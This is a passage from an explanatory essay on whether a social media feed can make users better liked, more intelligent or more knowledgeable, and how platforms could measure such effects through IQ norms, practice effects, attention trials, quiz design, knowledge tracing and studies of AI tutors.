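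The ratings also depend on which people the platform asks. Close friends already like the user, so their ratings have little room to rise, and strangers may have no opinion. Contacts who dislike the user may have unfollowed the user, so a sample of current contacts would miss them, just as an in-app survey misses people who have stopped using the app.

### Is being well liked zero-sum?

If being well liked means ranking above others, one person can move up only if someone else moves down. Several standard measures work this way. Target effects add up to zero within a group, and so do social preference scores once researchers have standardised them within a class. If every pupil must name exactly three classmates, one pupil can gain a nomination only if another loses one. None of these measures would show an effect if a feed made a whole class fonder of one another.

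The amount of liking in a group can change, however. Suppose Carla, the harsh rater in the group of four, rates each of the others two points higher. The average ratings that Ana, Ben and Dev receive each rise by 0.67 points, and Carla's average stays the same. The group mean rises from 6 to 6.5, but every target effect stays the same. A platform that wants to make all its users better liked should therefore track the average rating they receive, and use target effects only to identify who is being left out.

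Attention is harder to share out, because a place near the top of a feed can go to only one post at a time. Moving attention from one user to another can still do some good overall if a newcomer's third like means more to them than a celebrity's three-thousandth. LinkedIn's researchers concluded that their redistribution was worthwhile because members who had received little feedback gained more than the others lost. But they measured this gain in posts and likes, and it was uncertain, with p-values of 0.09.

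## Can a feed make people more intelligent, and would a test show it?

Psychologists have worked on intelligence tests for more than a century, so a platform could measure its users' intelligence far more precisely than their happiness or how well liked they are. But a score can rise without much change in the ability it is meant to measure, and most people score higher the second time they take a test, whatever they read or watched in between.

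### What an intelligence test measures

Linda Gottfredson defines intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. She distinguishes it from book learning and from skill at taking tests. *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes her definition.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) analysed ten tests taken by about 1,100 Scots aged 70 and found that every pair of tests correlated positively, at between 0.16 and 0.62. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or *g*. Below it are narrower abilities, two of which matter most here. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, such as working out which shape completes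 a pattern, without relying on knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skills that people have built up, such as vocabulary (*Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement*).

Test publishers convert the number of correct answers into an IQ by comparing it with the results of a representative sample of the same age:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is a person's raw score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the sample's mean and standard deviation. If the sample averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8, and Ana gets 46, her IQ is 111, which is higher than about 77% of people's. Because IQ measures a person's position relative to others, the average would return to 100 if a feed made everyone better at the test and the publisher then drew a new sample. To measure the improvement, a platform would have to keep using the old mean and standard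 deviation or compare raw scores.

A full set of tests, which takes an hour or more, has a reliability of around 0.95. The typical error in one person's score is then $15\sqrt{1-0.95}$, or 3.4 points. A five-minute phone test with a reliability of 0.7 would have a typical error of 8.2 points.

Higher scorers also tend to do better at school and work and to live longer. *Does Students’ Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship* gives correlations between scores and school performance of about 0.44 for grades and 0.61 to 0.77 for standardised tests. However, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve these outcomes. A platform could therefore raise its users' scores without giving them the benefits that usually go with high scores.

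### Is a higher score a gain in intelligence?

If *g* rises, scores on every test should improve in proportion to how strongly the test reflects *g* (its loading). If people have only learned a particular skill, scores should rise mainly on the tests that use it. In this invented example, both kinds of change raise the average score on four tests by the same amount.

| Test | Loading on *g* | Gain if *g* rises by 0.3 SD | Gain if people only learn words |
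|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Completing patterns | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mental arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reaction speed | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Ritchie and colleagues looked for these patterns in the Scottish data. Most participants had taken an intelligence test at age 11, so the researchers could check whether those who stayed in education longer did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted. They compared three models, in which education improved test results through *g* alone, through *g* and some specific skills, or through specific skills alone. The third model fitted best. In it, education was linked directly to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story.

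All three models fitted the data well, so the result favours an effect on specific skills but does not rule out some effect on *g*. People also chose how long to stay in education, and the study had only one childhood test to adjust for earlier differences between them. Still, the result gives a platform good reason to use several different tests, including some of skills that people do not practise on its feed.

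A user who gets better at seven kinds of mental task has gained something useful, even if their *g* has not changed. But it would be misleading to tell them that the feed had made them more intelligent in general.

### What a year of school does

The best evidence that experience can raise intelligence test scores comes from schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. Because children who score well tend to stay in school longer, the meta-analysis included only studies with one of three designs that account for this.

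| Design | Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | People with the same earlier score who then had more or less education | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who did not | 2.1 |
| School-entry cutoff | Children of almost the same age in different school years | 5.2 |

The average across all estimates was 3.4 points, but the study designs differ too much for that figure to mean much. The cutoff studies tested children of about ten, often on subjects they had just been taught. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of those subjects and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that had checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

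The earlier-score design has a different weakness, measurement error in the earlier score, which *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines. Suppose future university students average 110 on a test at 16, everyone else averages 95, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. If a future student and another pupil both score 100, the best estimate of each one's true level is 0.8 times the score plus 0.2 times their group's average, which gives 102 for the future student and 99 for the other pupil. Even if university has no effect, the student will probably be 3 points ahead on a later test. Spread over a three-year degree, that is one point per year, which is most of the 1.2 points in the table. The paper found that the effect of higher education shrank once its model accounted for this error.

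Changes in schooling laws provide the most convincing evidence. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different places, and each extra year added about 3.7 IQ points to young men's scores when they entered military service. Across all the studies of such laws, the gains were as large in old age as at 18. But these laws affect only people who would otherwise have left school earlier, and a feed's users may have less to gain.

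The 2.1-point estimate gives a rough idea of what a feed could achieve. Suppose a feed taught as well as a school does, and Ana used it for half an hour a day. In a year she would get 183 hours of teaching, about a fifth of a 900-hour school year, and would gain about 0.4 points, or 0.028 SD. By the formula used for wellbeing, detecting this would take about 20,000 people per group. Because intelligence tests are precise, giving everyone a full test beforehand as well would reduce that number. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.9, about 3,800 per group would be enough. Building a feed that teaches as well as a school would be harder than detecting its effect.

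### Why brain training disappoints

Puzzles seem a more direct way to raise intelligence, and a feed could easily include them. Their value depends on transfer, the improvement in one task that comes from practicing another. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* distinguishes near transfer, to tasks that resemble the trained one, from far transfer, to tasks with no obvious strategy in common. Only far transfer would make users more intelligent in general.

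In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues published an experiment in which 11,430 people trained online for six weeks. Participants improved at every task they practised, but showed no sign of improving at other tasks, even closely related ones. *Online games training aging brains* objects that many of Owen's participants trained too little, and reports modest improvements in reasoning among older people who played training games. But its participants did not improve on its measures of working memory, divided attention or switching between tasks.

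Later research has mostly supported Owen's result. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training, and found smaller benefits in better experiments. Benefits were smaller when the comparison group did another activity than when it did nothing, presumably because people try harder when they think they have had a useful lesson. *Cognitive Training*, by the same two researchers, combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. Near transfer remained after they corrected for placebo effects, but far transfer disappeared once they also corrected for the tendency to publish positive results.

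*Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports a 2025 trial in which a commercial app did no better. The researchers assigned 103 healthy older adults to three months of training with the app or another activity, and the app's users improved at its exercises but at nothing else that was measured. Most trials are too short to show the effects of years of practice, but Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019) compared 60,222 people in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* and found no advantage in memory, reasoning or verbal ability among those who said they trained.

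These results are more consistent with the evidence on schooling than they first appear. People get better at what they practise, and school gives them thousands of hours of practice at reading, calculating, remembering and concentrating, which are all skills that intelligence tests require. A feed that offers a daily number puzzle will probably make people better at number puzzles.

### How much a second test adds

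Practice effects apply to intelligence tests too. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, people who retake an identical test gain 0.37 to 0.42 SD on average, or about six IQ points. That equals the gain from three years of schooling by the change-in-the-law estimate. A different version of the test reduces the gain to 0.22 to 0.23 SD, but only if the questions really are different. If only superficial details change, the gain is almost as large as with an identical test. Some of the gain lasts for years.

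Part of the gain may be real learning, but people may also be less nervous or know a trick for that type of question. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists these three kinds of explanation, and a higher score alone doesn't show which of them apply.

A platform that tested Ana in January and again in June might therefore credit its feed with six points she would have gained anyway. Random assignment solves this problem if both groups take the same number of tests, but on a platform they may not. *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing* cites gains of about a quarter of an SD on the second test and a further fifth on the third, or 0.45 SD in total. Suppose 10% of the new feed's users have taken three tests, perhaps because the feed brings them back more often, while everyone else in both groups has taken one. The new feed's average will be 0.045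 SD higher from practice alone, which is more than the 0.028 SD from a feed that taught as well as school.

Scores tend to level off at about the third test (*The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*). A platform could therefore give everyone three practice tests before the experiment, and then test both groups on the same schedule. This would take a lot of users' time, and those who agreed would probably be unlike typical users.

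### Short videos and attention

Most research on how feeds affect thinking concerns harm, especially from short videos. In *Feeds, feelings, and focus*, Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use of short videos was associated with poorer cognition (a correlation of −0.34), particularly poorer attention (−0.38) and impulse control (−0.41).

These correlations are substantial, but they are weak evidence about intelligence. The figure for cognition comes from only 14 studies, most of them on attention or impulse control. Nguyen and colleagues found no association with reasoning, the ability closest to fluid intelligence.

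The correlations also can't establish that the videos caused poorer cognition. In 87% of the studies, researchers only measured how viewing correlated with other characteristics, and people who struggle to control their impulses may find it harder to stop swiping. The way researchers measured use makes this explanation more likely. Silicon Canals points out that cognition had only a weak link with minutes spent watching, but a much stronger one with scales of addiction-like use. Someone who reports being unable to stop watching is already reporting poor self-control, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that found a correlation between watching short videos and poorer sustained attention, but no significant change in attention in a long-term experiment.

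*Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of young people, has the same limits. It covered 42 studies with nearly 47,000 participants and found mild to moderate associations with inattention, impulsivity and weaker working memory, according to ABP Live's *Watching Too Many Reels?* Following children over time gives somewhat stronger evidence. One study that did so found that social media use predicted later inattentiveness, but inattentiveness did not predict later social media use, as the researchers describe in PsyPost's *Social media not gaming tied to rising attention problems in teens*. Watching videos did not predict inattentiveness, which does not fit the theory that videos are to blame.

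Laboratory experiments can show cause and effect, but only over minutes. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) interrupted 60 people who were trying to remember to carry out a planned action. Their performance fell after a break spent on TikTok, but not after one spent on Twitter, on YouTube or doing nothing. Each of these four conditions had only about 15 people. In June 2026, *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* reported a similar impairment in one version of such a task, but none in a version with a single cue. Forgetting a planned action after ten minutes of TikTok also doesn't show that someone has become less intelligent.

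### Two weeks without mobile internet

The best experiment on attention outside the laboratory blocked all internet access on people's phones, not just feeds. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to the block for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. One group started immediately, while the other waited two weeks.

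To measure sustained attention, the researchers used a five-minute task in which pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another. People press a key for each city, which is 90% of the pictures, and must hold back for each mountain. The score combines the two kinds of error:

$$d' = z(\text{share of cities pressed}) - z(\text{share of mountains pressed})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who correctly presses for 98% of cities and mistakenly presses for 24% of mountains scores 2.05 + 0.71 = 2.76. If they press for only 20% of mountains, the score rises to 2.90.

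The actual improvement was about that big. The group that started immediately went from 2.75 to 2.91, while the waiting group went from 2.85 to 2.81. Because the waiting group did not improve on its second attempt, practice probably doesn't explain the difference. The waiting group then improved to 3.00 during its own two weeks offline. Castelo and colleagues compare the effect with ten years of age-related decline.

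Wellbeing improved too, by roughly 0.27 SD relative to the waiting group, and attention improved by a similar amount. Those figures come from converting the averages that Castelo and colleagues published. Their own effect size for wellbeing, 0.46, can't be compared directly with the 0.060 SD from leaving Facebook in 2020. They divided the average change by how much the changes varied between people, which is a different unit from the SD used for the Facebook experiments. After conversion, wellbeing rose by about three times as much as when people left Facebook in 2018, rather than the five times that the researchers suggest.

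Only a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The researchers did not exclude the others, which avoids one source of bias, but their main attention analysis covers only the 244 people with results from all three tests. Most participants also wanted to use their phones less and knew what the study was about, which could easily have affected their answers about wellbeing and perhaps how hard they tried on the attention task.

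The trial doesn't show what caused the improvement in attention. Time outdoors, socialising and sleep statistically explained part of the gains in wellbeing, but none explained the gain in attention. Daily phone use fell from 314 minutes to 161, and the block removed email, maps and games along with every feed. A better-ranked feed that people used just as often might not improve their attention.

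Later trials have not separated these causes. *Progressive Smartphone Restriction Combined with Psychoeducational Guidance and Pre-Sleep Autonomic Regulation*, published in January 2026, reports better sleep and cognitive performance among active students when researchers added guidance and breathing exercises to a phone restriction. Both groups restricted their phones, so the comparison tests only the additions. Restrictions are also hard to keep. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which only 10% of 346 young adults stayed under 30 minutes a day for even one week. Re-ranking would not depend on willpower, but none of these trials tested it.

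### Narrower targets

A platform might do better to aim at something more specific than intelligence. The table lists four candidates.

| Target | Typical test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | The task with cities and mountains | Tiredness and effort affect the score |
| Reasoning skill | Unfamiliar everyday problems, such as judging a claim based on a small sample | People may learn only that type of problem |
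| Open-minded thinking | A questionnaire, or rating arguments for and against one's own view | The approved answers are easy to guess |
| Need for cognition | A questionnaire about enjoying demanding thought | Enjoying thinking is different from doing it well |

Sustained attention has the best experimental support, from Castelo and colleagues, but a feed is an odd way to improve it because their participants improved while using their phones less. A platform that acted on this result might have to show people fewer posts.

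Reasoning is a better skill for a feed to teach because people can learn some of its rules quickly. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett found that a short lesson on why small samples mislead improved people's reasoning about everyday problems. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that a single training video reduced several common biases in judgment, and much of the improvement remained two months later. A feed could show such a video to millions of people. But participants in the experiments had agreed to take part, whereas users might scroll past it. A fair test would give people problems that look nothing like the examples in the video, weeks after they watched it.

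Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* followed German secondary school students and found that need for cognition increased more over time in those who started with higher fluid intelligence, possibly because success makes thinking more enjoyable. A feed might encourage this tendency by offering articles that are demanding but within the user's reach, but this is a guess, since the study did not test any way of raising need for cognition.

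Open-minded thinking is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. On a questionnaire, users can agree that people should consider such evidence without ever doing so themselves. A test in which users rate arguments is harder to fake. Suppose Ana supports a new tram line and rates an argument for it 8 out of 10 but an argument against it only 5, although independent judges consider them equally strong. Her bias is 3 points. If a feed shows her better arguments from opponents of the tram and the gap falls to 1, she may have become fairer. The platform should also check the ratings, because she could close the gap by rating both arguments low.

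## How could a feed tell whether its user has become more knowledgeable?

Before a platform can test whether a user has become more knowledgeable, someone has to decide what that user ought to know. A teacher can set an exam on the material a class has covered, but nobody plans what people should learn from a feed. In one evening it might show a user an explainer on heat pumps, a clip about octopuses and a rumour about a local politician.

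### What counts as knowledge

Suppose Ana watches the explainer. She may come to believe, correctly, that a heat pump usually delivers more energy as heat than it uses as electricity. She may also understand why: the pump moves heat from outdoors instead of producing it, so it works less efficiently on very cold days. She may learn a skill, such as estimating how much a pump would save her. She may also know the limits of what she has learned, for instance that she can't judge from a three-minute video whether her own building is suitable.

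A quiz can check Ana's beliefs, but she could pass it by remembering sentences from the video. The platform has to ask something the video did not answer to test her understanding, and give her an actual heating bill to test her skill. It can test whether she knows her limits by asking how sure she is of each answer. One standard penalty is $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is her stated probability of being right and $x$ is 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Her average penalty is lowest when she states her real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, her average penalty is 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.33 if she says 90%.

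No test covers knowledge in general. People who know a lot about one subject tend to know more about others too, so a vocabulary test can be used to estimate crystallised ability. But people can learn more about one subject without learning more about any other. A feed that teaches Ana about heat pumps will not improve her score on a history quiz.

What a quiz covers can therefore decide the result. People who left Facebook in 2020 knew less about the news but may have become better at rejecting false stories, so a platform could have reported a loss or a gain depending on the quiz. In *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, Hofman describes the same difficulty in a classroom experiment. More than 400 English pupils studied history passages, some with a chatbot's help. Many asked it about things outside the text, such as Nelson Mandela's life story.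 The test three days later covered only the passages, so it could not measure anything they had learned from those questions.

### How a test works

Once someone has chosen a subject, the platform can test the user on a sample of questions from it. Suppose Ana wants to learn the 2,000 most common words in Portuguese and knows 60% of them. If the platform asks her about 50 words chosen at random, her score will typically be off by $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50}$, or about 7 percentage points. With 200 words, the error is about 3.5 points. If the platform only needs to compare two large groups, it can ask each user about a few words, chosen separately for each user, because the errors average out.

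Multiple-choice questions add a complication, since people sometimes guess correctly. If someone knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest, their expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/m$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

On a test with four options per question, people who know 60% of the answers and guess the rest will score 70% on average, while people who know just as much but leave the rest blank will score 60%. Correcting for guessing therefore matters when a feed changes people's willingness to guess. The correction assumes that people who don't know an answer have no idea at all, so it is only approximate for someone who can rule out two options.

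A platform can't keep asking the same questions, because people remember them, and new questions may be harder or easier. Item response theory deals with this by estimating a person's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a person with ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

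The chance of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, and 73% if ability is one unit higher. Suppose Ana gets 73% in January on questions of difficulty −1, and 50% in June on questions of difficulty 1. Her estimated ability has risen from 0 to 1, even though her score has fallen.

The model uses question difficulties estimated from many people's earlier answers, and it assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for everyone. A feed can easily break this assumption by promoting a post that contains the answer to one question. That question becomes easier for the feed's users, and the model's estimate of their knowledge of the whole subject rises. The simplest version of the model also ignores guessing, so multiple-choice tests often use an extended version in which the chance of a correct answer never falls below a minimum.

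### Updating an estimate after each answer

Exams measure what someone knows at one point in time, but teaching software has to determine after each exercise whether the student should move on. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, keeps a running estimate of the probability that a student has learned a particular skill. It allows for students who know the skill but slip, and for those who don't know it but guess correctly.

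Suppose the software starts with a probability $L$ of 0.4 that Ana can form the past tense of regular Portuguese verbs. The chance of a slip, $S$, is 0.1 and the chance of a lucky guess, $G$, is 0.25. If she answers correctly, the new estimate is

$$L' = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S)+(1-L)G} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.25} \approx 0.71$$

She may also have learned something from doing the exercise. If a student who lacks the skill has a 0.1 chance of acquiring it from each exercise, the estimate rises to 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.1, or about 0.74. The table continues for four more exercises.

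| Ana's answer | Estimate before | After her answer | After the chance to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Correct | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Software of this kind often moves on once the estimate passes 0.95, which takes five exercises here and would have taken three without the mistake. The standard model does not include forgetting, so an estimate of 0.97 in March would still be 0.97 in June if Ana had not practised in between.

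A feed could run the same calculation, but most of the behaviour it records is weak evidence of knowledge, far weaker than the answer to a single quiz question. Suppose a platform treats watching a grammar video to the end as a correct answer. If 90% of people who know the grammar finish the video, and so do 80% of those who don't, a complete view raises the estimated probability that the user knows the grammar only from 0.40 to 0.43.

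### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people whether a post taught them something would be much easier, but people are often poor judges of their own learning. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge asked users a question like this about each platform.

In *A Little Bit of Knowledge*, Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019) tested what people learn from news previews on Facebook. They randomly assigned 990 Americans to read a newspaper article about genetically modified food, look at a mock feed of four previews, including one for that article, or read nothing. Everyone then answered six factual questions and estimated how many they had got right. The table gives estimates for someone with an average appetite for strong emotions, which affected the results.

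| What people saw | Correct answers | Answers they thought were correct | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 2.74 | 0.91 |
| Feed with preview | 2.06 | 2.66 | 0.60 |
| Full article | 3.71 | 3.73 | 0.02 |

The preview taught people a little, and the article taught them about eight times as much. People who read only previews overestimated their knowledge, as Anspach and colleagues warn, but people who had read nothing overestimated theirs even more. After seeing the feed, the people who most like feeling strong emotions overestimated their score by a whole question, while those who like it least judged theirs accurately. So the previews seem to have made some people more realistic about their knowledge and left others about as overconfident as if they had read nothing.

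Students can learn more from a class that they feel taught them less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 149 physics students at Harvard. In one class, half the students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions, while the other half listened to a polished lecture on the same problems. The two halves swapped methods for the next class. Students scored 0.46 SD higher on a test after the group work than after the lecture, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 SD lower.

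TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* suggests that students misjudge how much they have learned because beginners are bad at judging their own ability and because people mistake a smooth explanation for their own understanding. The second reason has experimental support. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* describes a study in which students watched either a fluent or a halting lecture with identical content. Those who saw the fluent one thought they had learned more, but their test scores were no better.

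*Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This pattern did not hold in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. Those students already had degrees and a year of medical training, so they may have been better at judging their own progress. Most people who scroll past a video on heat pumps are beginners, so the Harvard result is more worrying for a feed. If a platform ranked posts by how much users felt they had learned, it would probably favour smooth explainers over posts that made people stop and think.

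Showing people their test results may not change their minds about how much they know. The National Academies' *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) points out that a student who feels they understood something but gets a low score may doubt the test before they doubt their own sense of understanding.

### When practice scores and exam scores diverge

Platforms could measure how well people perform on tasks such as puzzles or exercises in the app, rather than what they feel, but an experiment with AI tutors shows that this can be badly misleading. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without any help.

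The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had their textbook and notes, while others had a chat interface to GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third set had a version that was given the correct solutions and common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. This table is based on figures from the researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which gives them as percentages of the maximum score.

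| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The chatbot that gave hints more than doubled practice scores but made no significant difference to exam scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the changes in exam scores as −0.19 and −0.01 standard deviations, respectively. A company that looked only at practice scores would have preferred either chatbot to the textbook.

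Asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who got hints thought they had done better in the exam. The most common message to the ordinary chatbot was a request for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. Models have improved a lot since then, but the researchers found that copying did more damage than the errors, so a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily have helped. The experiment covered one subject at one school, and the exam came straight after practice, so it can't show what pupils remembered weeks later.

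Larger datasets from ordinary schoolwork show a similar pattern. David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu tracked 27,000 Chinese pupils, about 80% of whom used AI. After six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18%, but they scored 20% below non-users in exams, according to the Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?*. Homework scores had once predicted exam results, but now the pupils with the highest homework scores were more likely to do worse in exams. Pupils chose whether to use AI, so part of the exam gap may reflect existing differences between users and non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had little loss in exam scores.

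*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using data from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. It compares problems students can easily hand to a chatbot with problems they can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them.

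Some newer trials are more encouraging. *StudentBench* (2026) gave students a test, an hour of tutoring by an AI or a human, and then a test with different questions. For the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, the gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, meaning they differed by less than 0.25 SD. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports an exploratory trial with 165 British pupils. Those with support from an AI model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes found that undergraduates who used a chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar topic scored higher than those who did not, and the advantage lasted a week.

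A Stanford review in November 2026 found only 52 studies, out of 1,686 papers, that could test cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice problems than when it did their work, though neither use helped consistently. Testing students without AI revealed these results. In the history experiment that Hofman describes, pupils who took notes remembered more after three days than those who had only the chatbot, yet many pupils rated the chatbot as more helpful.

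### Can software learn what to teach next?

To teach Ana, a feed would have to choose what she sees next based on what she already knows. Researchers have worked on this problem since 1962, when Richard Smallwood wrote a dissertation at MIT on teaching machines that adapt to the student. The usual approach now is reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones lead to a reward, such as a higher test score.

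By the end of 2018, researchers had run 41 experiments comparing sequences chosen in this way with simpler ones. In just over half of them, the learned sequence was significantly better than every alternative. The share was highest for flashcards, at 11 of 14. Learning the Portuguese word for "chair" neither helps nor hinders learning the word for "table", and psychologists already had good models of how people forget vocabulary. Richard Atkinson had used one in 1972 to choose which German words students should practise.

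Results were much weaker when topics depended on one another, as fractions and number lines do, and no experiment of this kind showed a clear win over all the alternatives. Most of the successes were only over random sequences or other weak competitors, and only 3 of 15 experiments in real classrooms produced a clear win. These weaker results are more relevant to a feed, which is more like a classroom covering related topics than a set of flashcards.

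A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, describes software that assigned activities in an online course. The software's reward was the difference between students' test scores before and after the course, as *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* explains. The software did well against two alternatives when the researchers considered learning, the number of assignments and dropout together.

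The strongest recent evidence comes from a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). All students had the same lessons and AI tutor, but were randomly assigned either practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or problems chosen for them by software. Students almost never wrote a correct program on the first attempt, often because of a typing error, so ordinary knowledge tracing, which uses only right and wrong answers, would have detected no learning. The software instead used a language model to count each student's serious attempts and rate how productive their conversations with the tutor were. It then estimated the student's current level, simulated many possible sequences of problems, and gave them the first problem from the best sequence.

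Among the 770 students analysed, those given the personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam, which students took on paper without devices. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could be very small. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that seems generous, because they compare an exam on one short course with a year's general progress at school.

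Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent more time and made more attempts, and these differences statistically explained nearly all of its gain. Time on the platform was therefore a reasonable sign of learning in this course, where students spent it on set problems they had to solve themselves. It may be a poorer sign on a general feed, where users could spend an extra hour on anything.

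### What a course has and a feed lacks

The Taipei course had ten modules, each with 40 problems that tested known skills, but posts in a feed are not labelled with the skills they teach. A language model could probably guess which posts explain past tenses, but someone would still have to decide that past tenses matter. The simplest solution is to let users choose what to learn. Ana has told the app that she wants to learn Portuguese, so the platform could track her progress through a standard word list. That would not help with someone who opens the app to relax and does not want to learn anything in particular.

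Students in Taipei also had a reason to take the exam, because they could use the certificate in college applications. Ana would probably skip a quiz after a late shift, and the users who answered would be unusually curious or confident. A platform could pay a random sample of users to take part, but they could look up the answers at home.

The last difficulty is that a quiz right after a video mostly measures short-term memory, so the platform would have to quiz users weeks later, including those who had since stopped using the app. By then Ana would have seen thousands of other posts and talked to colleagues who might have told her the answer.

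Random assignment can separate the effect of the feed from everything else a user has seen and heard. A platform could write a hundred questions on subjects that matter to its users, find posts that answer them, and randomly decide which users see which posts. A month later it would ask each user one question. In the experiment by Anspach and colleagues, the preview raised the share of correct answers to the questions it covered from 39% to 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, the platform would need about 1,300 answers from people who had seen the relevant post and 1,300 from people who had not. If people forgot half of what they learned within the month, it would need about 5,300 from each group.

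## How can a slow outcome be turned into a score for a single post?

After some months, a questionnaire or quiz can show that one version of a feed did its users more good than another. But a recommender has to score individual posts, and a result for a whole feed does not show which posts caused the difference. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

### The effect of one post

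Suppose a feed shows each user 3,000 posts over six weeks, about 70 a day, and together the posts improve wellbeing by 0.06 SD, as much as leaving Facebook did in 2020. If every post contributes equally, each adds 0.00002 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take about 39 billion people per group, almost five times the world's population, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for whole feeds.

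Posts don't contribute equally, and one that persuades someone to see a doctor could matter more than the other 2,999 combined. But even to test a post with a hundred times the average effect, a platform would need 3.9 million people per group. It would also have to wait weeks for the result, and by then few people would still be seeing the post.

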